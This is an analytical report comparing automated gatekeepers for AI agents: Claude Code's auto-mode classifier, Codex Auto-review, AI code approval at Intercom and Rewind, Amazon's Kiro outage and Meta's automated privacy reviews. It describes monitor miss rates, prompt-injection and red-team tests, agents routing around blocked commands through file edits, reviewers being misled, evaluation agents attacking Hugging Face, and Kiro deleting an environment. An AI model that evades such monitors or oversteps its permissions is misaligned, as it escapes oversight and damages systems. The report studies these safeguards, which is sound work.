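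Auto mode did much worse when the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk of the task wasn't. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on 128 such requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 37% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Agents that couldn't use the expected command often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70% of the overreach and blocked 32% of the acceptable actions. The study used ambiguous requests on purpose, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary work. They do show a weakness in exempting project edits, because version control can restore a file but can't necessarily reverse what another program did after reading it.

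### Codex: a sandbox first, then a reviewer

In its default mode, Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands, but has no network access. Nobody reviews what it does there, but it must request approval for anything outside those limits. Until April 2026, users either answered these requests themselves or switched to a mode with no sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third option, in which a second Codex agent answers the requests.

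The reviewer is a separate agent because Codex is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the sandbox boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the requested action should run. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The sandbox therefore let 93% of actions run without review, and automated review cut interruptions from 720 to 3.

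The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This is a weaker measure of false blocks than it seems, because users approve many requests by reflex. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused may have been correct refusals, and it may have repeated some of the users' mistakes in the rest.

OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts. In a harder monitoring test, it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of sessions. The 99.3% covers only three categories of attack. The rate falls to 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate how uncertain these rates are. They also report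 that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises users who get too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first". If an agent often needs a particular scratch folder, the user should add it to the sandbox. If it keeps asking to run a project's tests, a narrow rule can allow that exact command. Making the reviewer more lenient instead may also lead it to approve unrelated requests. But a careless change to the boundary can be worse than a lenient reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI, like many Claude Code users, had allowed every command beginning with "python".

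### Comparing the two designs

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Normally runs without review | Read-only actions and edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer judges | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Included, except hidden reasoning |
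| Results of earlier actions | Removed | Included when relevant |
| Repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

If an agent runs a command that wipes a test database in the project folder, Claude Code sends the command to its classifier, while Codex can run it without review because it never leaves the sandbox. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that, for this reason, most of the harms in their own tests would never reach Codex's reviewer. Codex users therefore need to keep important data outside the sandbox, or at least keep a copy there.

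Auto mode has the opposite weakness, because a dangerous command that the classifier misses can damage anything the developer's account can reach. Claude Code's sandbox limits this damage, but it is a separate feature that users can combine with auto mode. The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues tended to take the same approach as Codex, giving agents more freedom inside a defined workspace and requiring approval for actions outside it.

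It's less clear which reviewer should make better decisions. Codex's reviewer reads more and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It is also more exposed to persuasion by the agent and to instructions planted in files. Anthropic's tests favoured showing the reviewer less, but they involved a different model and different decisions. The published miss rates don't settle the question either, because OpenAI's 9.7% for overreach comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real ones.

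### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never been able to see, where the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so neither miss rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

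Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex on prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the attempts weren't independent. If they had been, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%. The 42 successes in the Codex figure could likewise have come from as few as five scenarios.

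The comparison also measures the models more than the two reviewers. With no permission checks, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. The test is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's safeguards helped than that Anthropic's did, even though the Claude models did better overall. Part of OpenAI's reduction may have come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

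Both results apply to software available in July. On August 5, OpenAI released what *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes as safer Auto-review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities, so the Codex figure may be out of date. Claude's perfect score covers only the 72 scenarios, and *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that a later attack from outside that set succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

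### Which cost each guardrail lowers

These measures lower different parts of the cost formula from the first section.

| Guardrail | Main term it lowers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions and isolation | Share of harmful actions (d), and often the loss from a miss (L) | They block useful work, and gaps go unreviewed |
| Reversibility and staged release | Loss from a miss (L) | Some harms can't be undone |
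| Better detection | Miss rate (m) and false-block rate (f) | Some errors remain |
| Denial with a reason | Cost of a false block (B) | The agent may retry in another form |

Prohibitions and isolation both reduce the number of actions that need review. A prohibition blocks some harmful actions outright. Isolation makes others harmless, since a program with no network access can't send a password to a stranger, and it limits how far any remaining damage can spread. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along network routes it had deliberately left open. Isolation itself failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated security evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

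Reversibility and staged release, which made mistakes less harmful in the first section's example, don't help much if the agent can switch them off, so it matters that auto mode's default blocks include disabling automated code checks and releasing a production feature to more users. An agent that could do either freely could turn a small, recoverable mistake into a large one.

Better evidence may improve detection more than a smarter reviewer would. The text of a command may not show what it will do, as in the earlier "python3 setup.py" example. Wu and colleagues therefore built Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network disabled and gives a reviewer a short report of what happened. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

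To test it, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command set off hidden damage, each paired with a safe version that used the same command. A reviewer that saw the whole conversation but no report blocked 62% of the safe versions, and harm occurred in 18% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, it blocked 1% of the safe versions and harm fell to 8%. Replacing Claude Code's built-in auto mode classifier with Caper cut harm from 63% to 7% on these tasks and from 15% to 10% on a broader set of 682. The broader set is probably the better guide to everyday benefit, because the paired tasks were designed around damage that a text-only reviewer can't see. The researchers ran the auto mode classifier on an OpenAI model, so these aren't failure rates for the product as Anthropic ships it.

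Caper's snapshots can restore files, but they can't recall an email or a payment. In the same broader test, another system let the agent run commands first and undo them later. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than the 19.7% with no safeguards. Wu and colleagues cite credentials that nobody could take back after the agent had sent them.

Some actions fall outside all these measures. A change to a live payment system may need real network access, affect every customer at once and be hard to reverse cleanly. The remaining safeguard is detection, including the personal review that Anthropic recommends for high-stakes production changes.

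Whether that review is worth its cost depends on how carefully the person does it. Suppose one production change in a thousand is dangerous, the classifier misses 17% of those and a second review by a person costs $15. If the person catches half of what the classifier missed, the review pays for itself once a bad change costs more than about $176,000, ignoring false blocks. That threshold is about $330,000 at the low end of the classifier's 9% to 30% miss-rate range and $100,000 at the high end. But if the person catches only 5% of what the classifier missed, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, the threshold at the 17% miss rate rises to about $1.8 million.

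## Code changes with and without a human reviewer: Intercom and Amazon

A production change usually starts as a pull request, a proposal to add edits to a project's shared code. A reviewer reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, the author merges the edits into the shared code, and at many companies software then releases them to customers automatically. If something breaks, an engineer can revert the change, which means making another change that undoes it.

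A reviewer who approves a pull request is approving the final code, so a company can let a classifier handle an agent's commands and still have a person read every change. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, no longer requires human review for about a fifth of its changes. Amazon began requiring more human review after a series of outages, according to press reports that it disputes.

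### What auditors expect

Many companies forbid engineers to approve their own changes, a rule auditors call separation of duties. It is meant to give a second reader the chance to notice mistakes the author missed, and to force a dishonest engineer to deceive or recruit a colleague.

Software companies often have to show customers that they follow such rules. The usual evidence is a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, "the entity" authorises, designs, develops, configures, documents, tests, approves and implements changes to meet its objectives. Its guidance mentions a process for approving changes before they take effect. Neither the criterion nor its guidance requires the approver to be a person. Other criteria, on control activities and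 access, address separation of duties, and their guidance accepts alternative controls where separation isn't practical.

An auditor may still reject an AI approval, because auditors test the controls a company claims to have. If the company's policy requires a second engineer to review every change, each change approved only by AI breaches the policy until the company rewrites it. The company then has to persuade the auditor that the new control works.

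Companies differ on whether AI-written code can ship without human approval. Rewind, which backs up other firms' data, allows an AI to be the only reviewer of a low-risk change. But North (2026) writes in *Review is the bottleneck now* that it is unacceptable for an AI to write, review and ship its own change with no human checkpoint. When an agent has written the code at Rewind, a person must click the merge button and becomes the accountable engineer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, by contrast, reports 497 changes in four weeks that Claude wrote and an AI system reviewed, approved and shipped. Intercom worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process met SOC 2 and several other frameworks, though its post quotes no opinion from Schellman.

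The practical difference between Rewind and Intercom may be small. Rewind still requires a person to click "merge", which is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, but that person can click without reading anything. Intercom has what they call a switch, because the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. That engineer must also answer for the outcome.

Fraud is harder to deal with. If an AI system is the only reviewer, a dishonest engineer no longer needs an accomplice and only has to get the code past a program. The engineer may also be able to study what the program lets through. In its risk assessment, Rewind considered a malicious change and rated the risk as low after safeguards. Intercom does not report testing its reviewer on deliberately malicious code.

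### How Intercom's reviewer works

Intercom releases code hundreds of times a day, and a merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average. Agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases. Intercom's AI reviewer evaluates about 60% of all pull requests and approves 19.2% with no human reviewer. Intercom built the AI reviewer because people couldn't properly review that much code, and the company feared they would start approving changes at a glance.

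The reviewer splits the job among several AI sub-agents. One judges whether the author has described the problem well, and another checks that the code matches the description. Others look for safety concerns, logical errors and departures from good practice. The system also traces how a change affects other parts of the program. During a test on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line edit to some text. Intercom's engineers assumed it was wrong, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A human reviewer would probably have caught this only if they had worked on that rule recently.

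Intercom limits the size, complexity and scope of the changes its automated reviewer can approve. If a change is too large, the reviewer does not approve it, and the author is told to break it up. Intercom's reasoning is that small changes are easier to understand and undo. Any engineer can ask for a human review instead. Intercom doesn't publish its thresholds or a list of subjects, such as payments or passwords, that always go to a person.

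The size of a code change is a crude guide to its risk. North gives the example of a twelve-line change that adds an index to a database table with fifty million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down. A 3,000-line change that regenerates routine code from a template may be nearly harmless. Rewind therefore grades changes as low, medium or high risk based on what its AI reviewers find. Ordinary tested code then turns their findings into a decision, without using a model.

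Rewind also keeps a policy file listing code that always needs a human reviewer, which works much like the deny rules in Claude Code. It covers authentication, secrets, encryption and anything that changes who may approve future changes. Without that last item, somebody could get the AI reviewer to approve a change that removed the other limits. An AI system proposed a list for each codebase, and people rejected some entries and added others it had missed.

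Intercom labels every AI-approved change and keeps a searchable record of the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. Many human approvals leave less information. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* found that on 19% of merged pull requests, the reviews totalled fewer than three words. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss points out that a careful reading, a hurried click and an automatic rule can all leave the same entry in a project's history, and proposes keeping automatic merges recognisable as automatic, as Intercom's labels do. Intercom's record doesn't prove that a review was sound, but it gives an investigator some reasoning to check.

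### Which groups the revert rates compare

Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes to its backend (the part of the software that runs on servers), compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones. For the frontend, which customers see, the rates were 0.22% for AI-authored changes and 2.00% for human-authored ones.

These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. Intercom introduces them as covering AI-authored code beyond the approval system, but its next paragraph applies the same result to code "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline", which is a different group. If agents wrote 93% of changes and AI approved 19%, then people reviewed at least about four in five of the agent-written changes. The 0.53% would mostly describe AI-written code that a person had approved, so it can't show that AI approval is safer than human approval.

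Intercom gives only one revert rate for AI-approved changes. It comes from the company's pilot, where engineers reverted none of just over 100 changes. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Even a proper comparison of AI-approved and human-approved changes could mislead, because the AI reviewer approves only the easier ones. Suppose engineers revert 0.5% of small changes and 5% of large ones. If a program approved every small change based only on its line count, and people reviewed the large ones, the program's revert rate would be a tenth of theirs.

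Rewind acknowledges a similar effect. Its AI reviewer approves around 40% of pull requests, partly because many are one-line updates to a new version of an internal library. Engineers have already tested the library, so these updates carry little risk. North expects the approval rate to fall as the system takes on more original code.

The same problem affects the comparison by author, because people may write code themselves mainly when an agent has failed or the task is unusual. Suppose Intercom's engineers revert 0.3% of routine backend changes and 10% of difficult ones, whoever wrote them. That would produce the published rates if 2.4% of agents' changes and 52% of people's were difficult. With agents writing 93% of the code, only about 6% of all changes would be difficult, and people would write five-eighths of those. The gap could therefore come entirely from the kind of work each group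 does, but the post contains no evidence that it does.

Counting reverts also misses some failures. Engineers sometimes fix a faulty change with another edit instead of reverting it, particularly when an agent can write the fix in minutes. Changes with undiscovered security holes also don't get reverted for those holes.

Intercom's downtime figures are better evidence. Over nine months, downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. Because this figure covers the whole company, the drop can't result from sending the easy changes to the AI reviewer. It is good evidence that faster releases didn't make the service less reliable. It is weak evidence about the reviewer, because AI approved only a minority of the changes and Intercom was also changing many other things about how it built software.

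Other companies also report large gains in speed but have small safety samples. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that average merge time in the largest codebase at Vercel, a web-hosting company, fell from 29 hours to 10.9. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* (Bates) reports no production incidents from 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, a marketing-software company. The true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean more than one incident a week at Vercel's volume of more than 230 changes a week without a human reviewer.

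For a fairer test, a company could take the changes an AI reviewer was ready to approve, have people review a random half of them too, and compare the outcomes of the two halves. It could also plant faults and count how many each kind of reviewer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Intercom calls its pilot an experiment but doesn't describe doing either.

Rewind compared its AI reviewer's verdicts with people's. When a person also reviewed a change that the AI had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time. This figure would be more persuasive alongside those people's overall rejection rate. If they approved 98% of all changes without reading them, they would still agree with the AI's approvals about 98% of the time.

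### Past outages and human approval

Intercom also argues that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused past outages. It rightly concludes that human approval doesn't guarantee safety, but these outages provide very little evidence about whether AI approval is safer.

When people approve nearly all changes, they will have approved nearly all the bad ones, however good they are at reviewing. Before the AI reviewer existed, people approved every change that caused an outage because there was no other reviewer. Even after its introduction, a clean record for the AI could easily be luck. Suppose AI approved 5% of changes during a period with 20 outages, and its approvals were twice as likely as human ones to cause an outage. There would still be a 14% chance that people had approved all 20 of the changes responsible. A useful comparison would measure outages per approved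 change for each kind of reviewer, using changes of similar difficulty.

Intercom's argument also covers only outages caused by product changes, though North repeats it as a claim about every past outage at the company. A reviewer of product code would not have prevented most of Intercom's largest outages, which the company says had other causes, such as infrastructure faults and failures at outside suppliers.

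Independent evidence suggests that human code review is often superficial. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects. LGTM stands for "looks good to me", a common approval comment. Reviewers left no comments on 64.7% of the pull requests. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, so the researchers checked reviews by hand. They found superficial reviews 3.5 times as often among those without comments.

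It's less clear how much harm this did. Pull requests without comments tended to have more late commits, which are edits that authors make after approval, so that the final version differs from the one the reviewer approved. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often developers had to reopen the problems the changes were meant to fix. Either superficial reviews let through few additional faults, or counting reopened problems is too crude a measure to reveal them.

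Graphite, which sells code-review software, found that reviewers approved 46% of merged pull requests without a comment. On 8.4%, several reviewers all approved without commenting. Adding a second reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that the code gets read twice, and each reviewer may assume that the other has been careful.

Larger changes can make this worse. At Salesforce, code volume rose by about 30% with AI tools, and pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest ones levelled off or fell, which the company took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them. These findings support Intercom's claim that human review is a weaker safeguard than people assume, but they don't show that its AI reviewer is better than human review.

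### Amazon's Kiro incident

In February 2026, the Financial Times linked Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon, to an interruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro make certain changes. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

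The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also explained how the agent was able to do this. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

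In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account), not AI. It said that the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and in its rebuttal it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An incident might have occurred without affecting AWS customers, so the dispute may partly be about what counts as affecting AWS.

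"User error" and "AI error" can both accurately describe the December interruption. Reportedly, an engineer whose account had more access than it should have let Kiro use that access, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and no second person had to approve the deletion. Narrower permissions, a different choice by Kiro, or an attentive second reviewer would each probably have prevented the interruption.

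Amazon's comparison with other tools is right in that an engineer typing commands with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But the comparison leaves out how likely that was. An engineer might hold excessive permissions for years without ever deciding that deleting everything and starting again was the best way to make a change. In the first section's formula, the permissions raised the loss from a bad action (L), and the agent's judgment affected how often bad actions occurred (d).

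The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". The word is ambiguous in the same way here, because the company apparently never meant to allow the deletion but its access controls did.

Calling the problem "user error" suggests tightening permissions, while calling it "AI error" suggests improving the agent or giving it less freedom. "User error" also directs blame towards the engineer, although somebody else may have configured the role. Amazon rejected the idea that AI had caused the problem, but its remedies included mandatory peer review for production access.

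### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous software deployment. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents on the retail site within a week.

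Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, made the outages the main subject of a weekly meeting. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that he used a briefing note to require junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from more senior engineers on any AI-assisted changes. CNBC reported that he planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site.

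Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Without seeing the note, outsiders can't tell whether the newspaper misread it, the note described a plan that Amazon dropped, or the denial is wrong.

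A 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems may explain part of the disagreement. NDTV reported the reset, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider. Engineers had to document their changes to those systems and get two reviews before releasing them. If the rule covered every change, whether or not AI was used, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more human approval of AI-assisted code. This would not explain the specific claim about senior engineers.

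The cause of the outages is disputed too. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

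Amazon nevertheless called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", saying its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. As with Kiro, Amazon named only one of several causes. The wiki was out of date, the tool presented its old information as current, the engineer acted on the advice, and the systems failed to contain the mistake. Counting only AI-written code would miss this kind of failure, because a person can write every line while following bad advice from an AI tool.

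### Whether senior engineers could keep up

A senior engineer might well have caught the mistake that came from the wiki, because people who have worked on a system for years often know which instructions are out of date. An AI reviewer relying on the same wiki could repeat the error. Intercom's reviewer has a similar weakness, since it depends on written guidance that engineers must keep current. The case for senior sign-off is strongest where the necessary knowledge isn't written down.

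But the reviewer needs time to use that knowledge. North says that an engineer with a coding agent can open three, five or ten pull requests in a day. Suppose one senior engineer reviews the work of five colleagues, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. The table shows how long the reviews would take, and how much time each change would get if the senior engineer had three hours a day for review.

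| Changes per colleague per day | Changes to review | Time needed for careful review | Time available per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | 5 hours | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 25 | 8 hours 20 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 16 hours 40 minutes | Under 4 minutes |

At three changes each, the senior engineer is already short of time. They can let a queue build up, review less carefully or give up most of their other work. Managers would at least notice a queue, but hurried approvals would look the same as careful ones in the project's history.

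Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, objected that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the totals don't show how many potential reviewers left. Even without layoffs, Amazon could run short of reviewers if the amount of code grew faster than the number of people able to judge it.

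Senior sign-off is more realistic if it covers only the changes where a mistake would do serious damage. The reported reset is narrower because it applies to 335 systems and ends after 90 days. Even so, requiring two reviews for every change to those systems would double the review work if one was enough before. Rewind goes further and sorts individual changes, so that a senior engineer doesn't spend time on a typo in an important system. But the AI reviewer must then recognise dangerous changes outside the areas reserved for people. If it wrongly grades a change as low-risk, the engineer who would have noticed the problem may never see it.

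## Product launches cleared by software: Meta's privacy and risk review

A feature can work as its engineers intended and still do harm. If Instagram showed teenagers' locations to anyone who opened their profile, a code review might find no faults, because the mistake would be offering the feature at all. Companies therefore also review products before launch, asking what personal data a feature uses, who could get hurt, which laws apply and what has to change.

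At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, people did almost all privacy and risk reviews until 2025. Internal documents from that year described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Meta says press reports misrepresented the plan. A US government order sets out how Meta must review new products for privacy.

### What the FTC order requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has supervised Meta's privacy practices since 2012. In 2019 it alleged that the company, then named Facebook, had broken an earlier order, partly by misleading users about their control over their data. The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled the case for $5 billion. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) set new rules that will last at least 20 years.

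Before introducing or changing any product that uses personal data, Meta must assess the risks to that data, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent. It must record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection. If the risk is material, Meta must also write a longer statement that lists any other safeguards it knew of and explains why it didn't use them. The order's examples of material risk include products for minors and products that use health, financial or biometric information.

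The FTC's order does not require a person to conduct or approve each review. Like the SOC 2 criterion for code changes, it places the duty on the company. The order does call for human work in policing outside developers who use Facebook data, where it lists "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", but it has no such wording for Meta's own products. Meta must also reconsider its privacy programme when more efficient technology becomes available. An automated review could therefore comply if it properly assessed the risks and left the required record.

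The order does require Meta's chief executive and designated compliance officers to certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies in all material respects, and that they know of no material breach that Meta hasn't corrected or disclosed. They must also certify compliance with the whole order once a year. In its majority statement on the settlement, the FTC (2019) warned that false certifications would expose Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties.

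Zuckerberg gets a summary of the reviews that found material risks, but he doesn't have to read every review before signing his certification. Otherwise he may rely on his own knowledge, incident reports and written assurances from the staff who run the programme. He certifies the programme as a whole, and individual launches don't need his signature. If software overlooked a risk in one feature and nobody noticed, his certification might still be truthful. The threat of penalties gives him a strong reason to act on problems he knows about, but arguably less reason to look for others.

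An outside assessor does part of that search. Every two years, the assessor must judge how well the programme works from evidence such as documents, samples and interviews, without relying mainly on management's word. A committee of independent directors meets the assessor each quarter, partly without management, and Meta can remove the assessor only if a majority of the committee agrees.

The order covers only privacy and data security. In the order, "integrity" means protecting data from corruption, whereas Meta's integrity reviews cover topics such as violent content and false information. The review requirement doesn't cover a decision about whether a feature will spread falsehoods unless the feature also affects personal data.

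### The process in the leaked documents

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described the new process from internal documents obtained by NPR, the US public broadcaster. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system. The decision identifies risks and sets requirements, and the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements before launch. People no longer review projects by default, but they do if a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

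Suppose a team wants to show Instagram users which of their friends are nearby. The team answers questions about the data, the users' ages and how long Instagram will keep each location. The system might require the team to leave the feature off by default, exclude under-18s and delete locations after a day. Once the team confirms it has made those changes, it can launch the feature, even if nobody outside the team has asked whether a controlling former partner could use it to follow someone.

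This arrangement is hard to classify. A person still has to confirm something before the launch, so it isn't fully automated, but that person belongs to the team that wants to launch. Auditors who look for separation of duties would recognise this as a team approving its own work.

European users may see less of the change. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

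### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules that people have written in advance, such as standard requirements for deleting data. Issues that the system flags, or that the rules don't cover, go to people.

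In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote that Meta had moved from manual reviews to a more automated process and so needed fewer roles in some areas. Meta confirmed the cuts but not their number. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a post on a blog for compliance professionals, cites reports of more than 100 job cuts, apparently in the teams responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. The post gives two reasons to doubt that AI was the main cause. The quoted parts of the memo mention automation rather than AI, and Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. Without knowing the total number of risk staff, we can't tell how much human review Meta could still do after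 the cuts.

Meta published a fuller account in March 2026, written by Protti, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

| | Leaked documents, May 2025 | Meta's replies, mid-2025 | Meta's account, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Up to 90% of risk assessments | "Low-risk decisions" only | Manual work is to be "the fallback — not the default" |
| Role of the software | Gives an instant decision with requirements | Applies rules written by people | Does a first pass in most cases |
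| Cases for people | New risks, or at the team's request | Novel, complex, flagged or uncovered issues | The most novel and high-impact issues |
| Check on the software | Not described | Audits | Experts double-check and oversee |

All three accounts describe software handling routine cases and people handling unusual ones. The remaining dispute is partly about wording. Sherman says AI doesn't make the decision, but that doesn't establish whether a person does, because a fixed rule, like a language model, can clear a launch that no reviewer has looked at.

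The phrase "low-risk" is similarly confusing. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including youth risk and AI safety. Sherman confirmed that the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. But a decision in a sensitive area can still be low-risk, such as changing the colour of a button on a page for teenagers. Both sides could be right if the system reliably separates such changes from dangerous ones.

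The accounts conflict over who brings in a human reviewer. Allyn and Bond reported that product teams now make that decision, whereas Sherman described a system that sends cases to people. Protti described experts "double checking for accuracy" after the AI's first pass. The experts probably check only some results, because manual work would still be the default if they checked them all. Protti doesn't say how many they check, or whether they do so before the launch.

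### The case for automation

Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Protti. At 30,000, that would be about 120 per working day. Experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Software can complete the forms, check a proposal against hundreds of data-protection laws and apply the same standard each time. It can also examine a product while engineers are still writing the code, whereas a reviewer who first sees a nearly finished product has to demand expensive changes or let the problem go.

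Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated work, though she wanted people to check it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, also saw room for streamlining, but he worried that review would get worse if Meta automated too much.

Human approval at Meta has also failed badly, and one of the clearest examples comes from opponents of automation. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the policy, as had the company's chief ethicist.

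EPIC's main objection is that AI reproduces patterns. A system trained on Meta's past reviews would learn to accept whatever Meta had accepted before and would miss new kinds of harm. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also argue that many risks depend on social context. They give the example of Facebook letting advertisers target housing adverts by race. Technically this was just another targeting option, and the danger is obvious only to someone thinking about housing discrimination.

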